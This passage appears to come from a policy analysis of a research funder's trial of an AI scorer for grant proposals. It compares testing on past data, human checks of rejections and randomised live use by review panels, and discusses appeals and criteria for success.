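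The trial uses old projects, so nobody can lose a grant in it, which resolves the worry about equal treatment for now. The closed environments partly address the worry about data, though applicants might still want to know who runs them. Asking researchers for permission is fair to them but could distort the results if teams with unconventional projects were less willing to take part.

The reply leaves open how an applicant could appeal, and a trial on past data can't settle this because it produces no decisions to appeal. The reply also gives no standard for success. If the council finds a correlation of 0.2 between its AI and its experts, supporters could rightly say that human reviewers often do no better, and opponents could rightly say that the AI is barely better than guessing. The council could avoid that argument by deciding in advance what result would make it stop.

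### Past data, human checks or live use

Each route to acceptance gives a different group of people experience with the scorer:

| Route | Who learns about the scorer | What they can observe | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data first | Researchers and the funder's managers | Agreement with past decisions, simulated errors | How assessors and applicants would react |
| Human check on each rejection | A few checkers | Proposals the AI considers weak | Weak proposals that it lets through |
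| Live use by assessors | Reviewers or panel members | Its scores beside their own | Usually, whether it was right |

Testing a scorer on past data first is the safest approach, and a funder that finds it useless can stop there. But good results would mainly justify the managers' confidence, because reviewers would have to take the figures on trust. In laboratory studies, people gave a model's stated accuracy less weight once they had seen it perform.

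Checking every rejection protects applicants from some of the AI's worst mistakes and lets the funder tell them who turned them down. But it is a poor way for the checkers to learn how good the scorer is, because they see only its rejections. If they overturn a third of those, they may think badly of a scorer that sorts the other applications reasonably well. UKRI also plans to test desk rejection by its own staff, which would give it human decisions to compare with AI triage.

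Only live use could show whether assessors' confidence changes with experience, and UKRI's panels already have a suitable procedure. Each panel member evaluates several applications and records a preliminary score for each before the panel meets. UKRI could then show the AI's scores to a random half of the members, let everyone revise their own scores privately, and ask members at the beginning and end of the round how confident they are in the AI. The revisions would show how far members followed the AI. A second panel that never saw the AI's scores could rank the same applications, to check whether the revisions brought the two panels' rankings closer together.

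The preliminary scores would also help UKRI answer Moora's question about appeals. If a rejected applicant asked whether AI had led to her rejection, UKRI could look up how each panel member scored her application before seeing the AI's score.
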